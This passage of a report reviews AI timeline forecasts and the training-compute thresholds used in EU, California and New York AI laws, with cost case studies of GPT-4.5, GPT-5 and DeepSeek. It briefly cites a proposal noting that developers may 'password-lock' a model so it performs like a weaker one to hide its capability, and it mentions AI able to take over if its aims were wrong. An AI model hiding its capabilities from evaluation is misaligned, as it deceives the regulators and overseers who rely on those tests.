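Here *C* is the computation used in training, *ι* is the factor by which the developer increases running computation, and a higher *m* means that running computation is a worse substitute for training computation. In Davidson's example, *m* is 1. If *m* is 2, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP and run with 100 times the usual computation can do what would otherwise take 10³¹ FLOP of training. Past a certain point, extra running computation stops helping, and a task that is too hard for the model requires a larger training run.

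Davidson thought that running an AI model for longer on each task could reduce the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more, and bring his best-guess date forward by about five years. His reviewer found this option switched off in the forecasting model's default settings and wanted it on, because developers would obviously use it and the results were so sensitive to it. The option also makes it harder to use the training requirement as a definition, because two developers could train the same AI model with 10³⁴ FLOP and only the one with enough hardware to run it for longer would reach full automation.

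### GATE adds an economy

Davidson assumed how fast spending on AI would grow, an approach he called "hacky". GATE calculates spending from the state of the economy. It keeps a training requirement for automating all tasks and gives the share of tasks that AI can automate at each lower level of training. Users can read off the date for 20%, 50% or any other share without choosing one in advance.

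The economy in GATE produces goods with labour, equipment and a fixed resource such as land. AI adds to the labour. People consume part of the output and invest the rest in chips, in research on chips and algorithms, or in ordinary equipment. More chips and better algorithms let AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. Better algorithms improve the performance of every chip already in use, unlike better hardware designs, which improve only chips bought later.

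Epoch AI solved the model as if a single planner made all the investment decisions to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The planner pays for a larger training run only if the future benefits justify the consumption people give up now. This is similar to a cost-recovery condition, but it counts the benefit to everyone instead of the developer's revenue, so a system its developer gave away could meet it.

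In the basic version, the planner also knows in advance how much computation automation will take. Real investors don't, and a company that pays for research doesn't receive all of the benefit. GATE's optional settings for these two problems tend to reduce investment and delay automation, so the basic version probably gives dates that are too early if its other assumptions are right.

Economic growth in GATE depends on both what AI can do and what happens to people who lose their work to it. Users can assume that these people all move to the remaining tasks, or that they never work again. Output differs between the two cases, so growth could reach a threshold of 10% a year on different dates even if AI's abilities are the same. The model leaves out shortages of training data and productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, which could make the date earlier or later.

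### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published a model in December 2025 that defines each milestone by what an AI can do. The first is the *automated coder*, an AI that can replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company. The next is an AI that can also take over the company's research. A later milestone is what the group calls top-human-expert-dominating AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes this as AI that matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

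The forecast for the automated coder starts from task length, the time a skilled person needs for the longest software tasks that an AI can usually complete. METR measured a task length of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The forecasters estimate how task length grows with effective compute and decide what task length an automated coder must reach. From these, they calculate the effective compute it needs. They then project future effective compute from spending, chips and research, including the research that AI speeds up by writing code.

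A simplified example shows how this leads to a date. Suppose task length doubles whenever effective compute doubles, and a year of human work is 2,000 hours. Getting from five hours to one year takes a 400-fold increase in effective compute, and getting to three years takes a 1,200-fold increase. Starting in late November 2025, the dates would be:

| Task length required | Effective compute grows eightfold a year | Effective compute grows fourfold a year |
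|---|---|---|
| One year | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| Three years | April 2029 | January 2031 |

The actual model is more complicated because it allows each doubling of task length to need less extra compute than the one before, and because automated coding makes effective compute grow faster. METR's five-hour figure is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, so a forecaster who requires higher reliability has to start from a shorter task length.

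The price of training affects the dates in the table but isn't part of the milestone's definition. If investors lost interest and effective compute grew fourfold a year instead of eightfold, the coder would arrive later, but the test for recognising it would be the same.

### Why Kokotajlo's date moved

In April 2026 Kokotajlo reduced the task length he required for an automated coder from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

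The lower requirement explains only part of this. Task length takes about 1.6 doublings to grow from one year to three. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, so lowering the requirement brings the date forward by six or seven months. Most of a year remains to be explained. The most likely cause is faster growth in task length, because it shortens every doubling before the milestone, whereas the lower requirement removes only the last 1.6. In the table, switching to the faster growth rate brings the three-year date forward by 21 months, while lowering the requirement at the faster rate brings it forward by only six.

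This division is approximate. If task length doubled every six months, the lower requirement would save more than nine months. The share due to the lower requirement therefore depends on whether one applies it before or after updating the growth rate. If growth accelerates, the last doublings are the quickest, so the requirement matters less.

Faster growth is new information about AI, whereas the lower requirement is a new judgment about how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo could have revised that judgment without any new AI system appearing. A reader who saw only the two medians might take the whole year-and-a-half change as evidence that AI was progressing faster than Kokotajlo had expected.

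### A stricter AGI and a later date

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey gives a much later date for a much more demanding target. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier forecasting questions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

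That assumption makes the dates look earlier than they are. The median answer gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Half of 80% is 40%, so these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Without the assumption, the probability would reach 50% only after 2050. The calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

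Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder is about 22 years earlier than the experts' median for AGI. Much of that difference could come from the targets, since an AI could replace every programmer at an AI company and still be a mediocre lawyer. But Kokotajlo has also forecast AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a median of 2030. This target is in some ways harder than the Institute's, since it compares AI with the top experts instead of the 90th percentile. It is easier in another way, because "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. The Institute's target says "every", so a single occupation that AI couldn't master would delay its AGI indefinitely.

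Unless the panel expected a few such occupations to remain unautomated for many years, most of the 20-year gap must reflect disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues similarly think that different definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement among forecasts in general, but that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. The forecasts also overlap more than their medians suggest. According to *Broad Timelines*, Kokotajlo sees a 10% chance that his target will take more than about 25 years, which would be later than 2050.

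Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between the date when a capability first exists, the date when people use it widely and the date when it visibly changes society. The automated coder and Davidson's 20% and 100% milestones concern the first date, though Davidson's also require enough hardware. Output in GATE concerns the third. A researcher who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

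### A loose threshold for making plans

Ord deliberately uses a much vaguer threshold in *Broad Timelines*. He wants to know how long people have before AI disrupts their plans, so he looks for the point at which it dramatically changes civilisation. By then, AI might be able to take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, have made half of all people permanently unemployable, or have doubled the rate of technological progress, but Ord defines the threshold no more precisely than "something like that".

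He compares this to hikers climbing towards a cloud. The mist thickens gradually, so they can't say exactly when they enter it, but they were still right to bring ropes for the part with poor visibility. The concept was useful for planning the route and became less useful at the edge of the cloud.

Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three to 100 years. With so much uncertainty, it hardly matters if his definition is vague by two or three years. For example, he estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. A writer can decide whether to accept that risk without knowing which of Ord's three descriptions will come true first.

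Nobody could verify a forecast of a milestone as vague as Ord's. When a reader objected to this vagueness, Ord replied that if he forecast a precise milestone, he would also have to forecast whether it came before or after the deadline for making AI safe. That is a good defence of the threshold for long-term planning, but it doesn't give anyone a way to check his forecasts. The defence will also get weaker as AI improves. Ord says the threshold is already "a bit misty", and he mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that current AI should count as AGI. He disagrees, but a government that had promised to act when AGI arrived could spend years arguing about whether it had.

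Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for that purpose. Planners who had assumed a long wait should reconsider if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. These triggers only have to be easy enough to recognise that people revise their plans in time, even if they don't mark the moment when AI transforms society. A planner can use Ord's threshold to decide what to prepare for and these narrower ones to decide when to revisit the plan.

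### Dating the decisions instead of the AI

*Timelines to what? A proposal*, a 2026 post on the blog Multiplier, relies even less on defining a level of AI. It argues that people should usually forecast when the most important decisions about AI will be made, then adjust for how much influence they could have at different times.

The example is someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective each year until 2036. If they assume that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, they can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. Five years at 140% effectiveness produce as much as seven years at 100%, so the two choices are equal.

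The post replaces the single date with rough estimates from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who places 15% of the important decisions before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. A person who skips the degree works at normal effectiveness through the first two periods, for a score of 15 + 45 = 60. A person who takes it misses the first period but is 1.4 times as effective in the second, for a slightly higher score of 45 × 1.4 = 63. Decisions after 2036 don't affect the comparison because the degree no longer helps by then.

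The blogger then assumes that work before 2029 has three times as much influence, because fewer people are working on the problem and the companies and governments involved are easier to identify. With this assumption, skipping the degree scores 3 × 15 + 45 = 90, against 63 for taking it. The blogger admits that the threefold figure may be totally wrong, but skipping the degree scores higher as long as early work is more than 1.2 times as influential as later work.

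Changing the definition of transformative AI would affect this calculation only if it changed when the person expected the important decisions to be made. Capability forecasts still help estimate that timing. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031, but he expects many of the important decisions to come later, so a forecaster who treated 2031 as a deadline would ignore them.

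Sarma and colleagues briefly consider defining AGI by the computation used to train it. Officials may find computation easier to observe and regulate than ability, but the same amount can produce systems of very different ability. Developers can also keep their training just below a limit, and they often keep secret how much computation they used. The review therefore treats a computation limit as a rough aid to policy and leaves it out of its main forecasting framework.

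## Laws that classify AI models by training compute

The European Union, California and New York all have laws that set a training-compute threshold for AI models, though none uses it to define transformative AI. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models with "systemic risk", and the two states use 10²⁶ FLOP to identify "frontier" models. Both categories are much less demanding than transformative AI, for which Cotra's short-horizon median was 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The laws are still useful here because they apply a compute threshold to real systems, and legal duties depend on the result.

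### The EU's presumption

The EU's underlying test is capability. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*.

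The EU AI Act treats training compute as evidence of capability. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider, usually its developer, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

A provider can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by using evidence of its model's capabilities to show that the model doesn't present such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model with an experimental design that fails, and tests show that the model performs no better than others trained with a tenth as much compute. The company could use those results to argue that the model should not be classified as a systemic risk.

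The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It considers criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the model's types of input and output. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that matched the best in the world could therefore be classified this way. The Commission or the panel would first have to identify it, whereas providers must report models above the threshold themselves.

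The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the same approach to a lower threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. One example in the guidelines is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that meets this criterion but isn't general-purpose, because it can only transcribe speech. A model that doesn't meet the criterion is still general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

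In its guidelines, the Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It uses compute because it could not list precisely everything a general-purpose model must be able to do. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to foundation models (general models trained on broad data) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, fall only on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

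New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same scope, with the same compute threshold and revenue test. Governor Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Neither state lets developers rebut the classification or lets officials classify a model below the threshold as a frontier model. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore a frontier model and one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is not, regardless of how capable either is.

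| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | California SB 1047, committee version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Money test | None | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | Training cost over $100 million |
| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes | No | No | No |
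| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Vetoed in 2024 |

The vetoed bill SB 1047 classified models by training cost as well as compute. The version that a California State Assembly committee analysed covered only models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. The cost condition excludes models that are cheap to train, so it is the reverse of an affordability condition.

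The dollar threshold would soon have become harder to meet than the compute threshold, because a fixed sum buys more compute as chips get cheaper. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, estimated that a 10²⁶ FLOP run cost about $155 million in 2024 and that the price of computation halves every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost less than $100 million from some time in 2025 and about $30 million by 2029, when a developer would need about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach $100 million.

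New York's original law also defined a frontier model by both compute and cost, with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the cost threshold. A $30 million training run in 2029 could therefore produce a frontier model if it used enough compute, though the revenue test would still exempt a small company from most of the duties.

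### Why legislators count computation

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the main argument for using compute as a stand-in for capability. Among models with the same design and training method, those trained with more compute are generally more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so legislators can't regulate by capability alone if they want the rules to apply before training ends.

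A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold. The developer can also calculate the compute from the hardware. If 10,000 chips each have a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and average 40% of it, they complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the AI Act's recitals rely on this kind of planning to explain why a provider should know, before it finishes the model, that it will cross the threshold.

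Outsiders can check training compute without seeing the model, because a cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long. Capability is easier to hide. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an agency that would approve frontier models before release, points out that developers may be able to "password-lock" a model so that it performs like a weaker one unless the user enters a password. A developer could also try to hide compute by splitting a training run between two cloud companies, but regulators could counter this by requiring those companies to identify their customers.

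A high threshold also exempts small developers without requiring anyone to examine their models. At Scharre's 2024 price, a university with a $1 million budget could afford about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the US threshold. That amount would still exceed the EU's much lower threshold for general-purpose models, which carries lighter duties.

These are good arguments for using compute to decide which models to examine first, but they don't show that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. Scharre explains that the administration chose 10²⁶ because it was more compute than any publicly known model had used, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, and that nobody knew what models of that size could do. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, had already used about twice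 the EU's lower threshold.

Governor Newsom also raised the gap between size and danger when he vetoed SB 1047. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold but requires far less of developers, mostly transparency and reporting. These lighter requirements do less harm to a developer that shouldn't be covered, but the law still doesn't cover dangerous models below the threshold.

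### Fine-tuning, distillation and time to think

Developers usually train a model in stages. After the main run, they fine-tune it on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. A legal threshold that counted only the main run would miss a growing share of the training compute.

California and New York count all of these stages. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the main run and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the result a frontier model. New York's definition of a frontier developer also requires that the developer itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to exceed the threshold. A start-up that uses 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune another company's frontier model therefore seems not to meet that definition.

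The EU threshold is also cumulative, but under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for fine-tuning would therefore become a provider if the original model took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train (40%), but not if it took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (20%).

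Developers often keep the original model's training compute secret. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that if the company can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company in the example would then become a provider in both cases. SB 1047's committee version instead set a fixed threshold, covering anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model.

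Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, is harder to deal with. The small model can gain much of the large one's capability with a fraction of the computation. New York's original law covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment dropped this rule along with the $100 million cost threshold. A distilled model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is now well below New York's compute threshold, however much computation was used to train the larger model.

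None of the thresholds counts the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. In GATE's formula with *m* set to 2, a model trained with a tenth of the compute at the American threshold could match a model trained at the threshold if it ran with 100 times the usual compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) uses the term "pretraining frontier" for what developers can achieve just by enlarging the main training run. As other methods become more important, the size of that run becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

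Even the training figure depends on whether it includes experiments, abandoned runs and any use of other models to write training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that there is no standard method for deciding which of these to include. Epoch AI put GPT-4's final run at about $50 million, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company had spent $100 million on training. A model with costs like these could fall above or below a $75 million limit depending on whether the earlier work counted.

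### The falling price of a fixed line

*Certified Safe* illustrates how a compute threshold becomes outdated. In 2024, training a model as capable as one at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold cost more than $150 million. The paper predicts that this cost will fall to $1 million by 2028 and to less than $100,000 before 2030.

The figures come from Scharre, who combined the falling price of computation with improvements in algorithms. He assumed that a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years and that algorithms need half as much every 8.4 months. In the four years from 2024 to 2028, the price of computation falls by a factor of about 3.7 and the amount needed falls by a factor of about 52. Dividing $155 million by both gives about $0.8 million. His assumptions give these figures for other years:

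| Year | Cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run | FLOP needed for the capability that took 10²⁶ in 2024 | Cost of that capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 10²⁶ | $155 million |
| 2026 | $80 million | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | $11 million |
| 2028 | $41 million | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | $0.8 million |
| 2030 | $21 million | 2.6 × 10²³ | $0.06 million |

The cost of crossing the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold falls much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given capability. *Certified Safe* confuses the two when it warns that an agency that kept this threshold would soon be regulating anyone with a few chips. In 2028, a developer who spent $1 million would train with about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fortieth of the threshold, so the agency would have no authority over the model. The agency would reach small developers only if it lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms.

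Later evidence supports the forecast so far. Alexander reported threefold yearly progress in algorithms, slightly faster than Scharre's 2.7-fold. At Alexander's rate, the 2028 cost would be about $0.5 million instead of $0.8 million. This evidence bears on only one of Scharre's two assumptions, and the rate is an average. If the best new methods help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson's reviewer suggested, a small developer would gain less. Leading companies also keep many methods secret, so outsiders may have to wait longer for the same savings.

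By 2028, a capability that was at the frontier in 2024 may no longer be remarkable. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects of greater compute efficiency. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" lets each developer achieve more with a given amount of money. The leading developers have the most money, so they can stay ahead while everyone else reaches their old level.

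Whether legislators should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on which models they want to regulate. The EU compares a model with the most advanced models of the day, so it has a reason to raise its threshold as training runs grow. New York is concerned with absolute harm, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. If the capability that makes this possible takes less computation every year, New York has a reason to lower its threshold. A lower threshold would cover more small developers, who have the least money to spend on compliance.

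Scharre also gives a reason to keep the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest training runs reach 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, then at the rate of algorithmic progress he uses, it would take nearly five more years before a developer could match those models with 10²⁶ FLOP. Until then, anyone training such a model would have to exceed the threshold, even though weaker models would have fallen below it long before.

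The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to carry out a yearly assessment, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. From 2028, New York will publish an annual report that includes any recommended changes to its law. Under Scharre's assumptions, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by almost two-thirds in the year between reviews.

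### Replacing or supplementing the lines

The state laws use training compute to determine which models they cover, and then use capability to determine how developers treat those models. In New York, a large frontier developer must set its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, assess its models against them and describe how it will reduce the risk. The legislature therefore does not have to list every dangerous ability, but if a developer sets lenient thresholds, its models may not reach them.

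Some researchers would regulate companies instead of individual models, with a trigger such as how much a company spends on AI research (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company that spent billions would be covered even if each of its models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP or relied on long reasoning at run time. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly take this approach by testing a company's revenue, but revenue is a weaker sign of what a company can build than research spending is. A new laboratory can raise several billion dollars before it sells anything, and in its first years it would escape most of the duties in these laws however large its models were.

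A spending test can also miss capable models, because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. If Scharre's figures are right, a company could match a 2024 frontier model in 2028 for under $1 million, which is below any sensible spending threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* recommends more transparency from developers and closer attention to whichever technical bottlenecks replace large training runs. That would make the rules less dependent on one number, but officials would have to identify each new bottleneck before developers found a way around it.

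The Commission could still change its method. Its guidelines mention benchmarks as a possible way to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and it is still looking for measures that small developers could apply easily. A benchmark would identify an efficient model that falls below a compute threshold. However, developers can run a benchmark only once they have a model to test, and *Certified Safe* notes that AI models tend to master almost every benchmark within a few years, so a regulator would have to keep replacing the test, much as it now has to reconsider the compute threshold.

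Federal law may override the compute thresholds in US state laws before anyone revises them. President Trump's National Policy Framework calls for federal law to override state AI laws, including those that regulate "AI development", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is unclear what would replace the state thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a frontier developer's policy blueprint that also calls for federal rules to take precedence. The blueprint gives far more detail on overriding state law than on how to define or measure the thresholds that would follow.

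## Released models that rank differently by cost and by capability

A compute threshold is a good proxy for capability only if models trained with more computation are more capable. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was far more capable than its GPT-4.5, released that February, but probably took less computation to train.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. Only the differences between scores are meaningful.

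GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 on the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with an uncertainty range of 131.4 to 139.3. GPT-5 scores 12.8 points higher. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about 11 months of progress, although the two models came out only five months apart. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's task length. At that rate, 12.8 points corresponds to a nearly sixfold increase in task length.

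OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) bases its argument on how developers were training models at the time. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the main training run, as on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make extra post-training much more effective, so that a model could match an older one with about a tenth of the pre-training.

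Suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same post-training budget could match its performance with only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. These are Epoch AI's illustrative prices, and they are loose. In a note to the same article, Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is also rough, because it is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

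OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more experiments and more specially designed training tasks, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but the conclusion that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 doesn't depend on it.

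How much less is unclear, because even the figure for GPT-4.5 is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its list of the largest models and marks the estimate "low-precision". A comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies 3 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP lies between the two estimates.

The lower figure comes from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores. Where a developer gives no details, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from how much other models needed to reach similar scores. This overestimates the compute of efficient models. For example, it gave DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 10²⁴. It should also underestimate the compute of disappointing models such as GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5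 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Because the method assumes that compute and capability rise together, its estimates also can't show whether they did.

The ranking by cost may reverse if the cost includes experiments. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Those totals cover all of OpenAI's research, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase went to GPT-5.

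GPT-5 scored 150 on a setting that lets it reason at length before answering, so part of its lead comes from the computation OpenAI uses to run the model. But GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, also scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5, at 139.8, although the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap.

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be brief. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to match it in eight months, and any further increase would then be expensive. The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, seems consistent with this expectation. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. Training compute can therefore be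 a reasonable guide to ability over several years, even if the more capable of two consecutive models used less of it.

### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave far more detail about its costs. It released V3 in December 2024 and said in its technical report that the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model made by giving V3 more post-training. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of that extra training at $294,000.

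The V3 figure is plausible. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's chips have a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 2.8 million chip-hours could supply at most 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips would have needed to average a third of their top speed, which is high but realistic.

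DeepSeek also said that the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments. It did not say what those cost, but other companies' accounts give some idea. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

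If DeepSeek's share was in that range, final runs costing $5.9 million imply between $26 million and $61 million of research compute. That excludes staff. A hypothetical team of 150 people at $200,000 each would add $30 million for a year's work.

Hardware makes the biggest difference to the cost estimate. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. Most of those chips were still usable after V3, so attributing the full amount to that one model overstates its cost. Adding the purchase price to the rental cost would also count the same chips twice, because rental prices already include a share of the purchase price.

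| What the price of R1 includes | Approximate total | $10 million ceiling | $100 million ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's extra training only | $0.3 million | Passes | Passes |
| V3's final run as well | $5.9 million | Passes | Passes |
| Experiments as well | $26–61 million | Fails | Passes |
| A year of staff as well | $56–91 million | Fails | Passes |
| All of DeepSeek's hardware, instead of rent | Over $500 million | Fails | Fails |

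Which row applies depends on who is training the model. A company that wants to train its own R1 can read DeepSeek's papers and skip many of the experiments, so it might pay little more than the price of the final runs. The first developer has to pay for the failures too. The condition "affordable to train" is ambiguous unless it specifies which of these companies is paying.

Denain and Wu looked for this advantage in their data. Companies that copy the leaders should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax may also have had unusual help. Anthropic says it collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which it could use as training data. Anyone estimating the cost of a model trained this way must decide whether to include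 part of Claude's cost.

R1 and xAI's Grok 3 also show that two models with the same ability can fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index and Grok 3 scored 138.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 140 times as much as R1. Grok 3 is above both the European and the American thresholds, and R1 is below both.

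### Recent models and the 2020 compute line

Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP is much higher than either legal threshold. It assumes 2020 algorithms, so the fair comparison is with a recent model's effective compute.

As of September 2025, Grok 4 had the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic progress had halved the compute requirement every 2.5 years since 2020, as Cotra roughly assumed, five years of it would multiply Grok 4's effective compute by four, to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The threefold yearly progress that Alexander reported would multiply it by 243, to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Even sixfold yearly progress would bring it to only 3.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 39% of the 10³¹ FLOP line.

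A year later Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, probably mainly because developers keep their training compute secret. According to the same page, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the largest run would have reached about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4. This is probably too high for the best models, because training compute for most leading models up to 2025 grew much more slowly.

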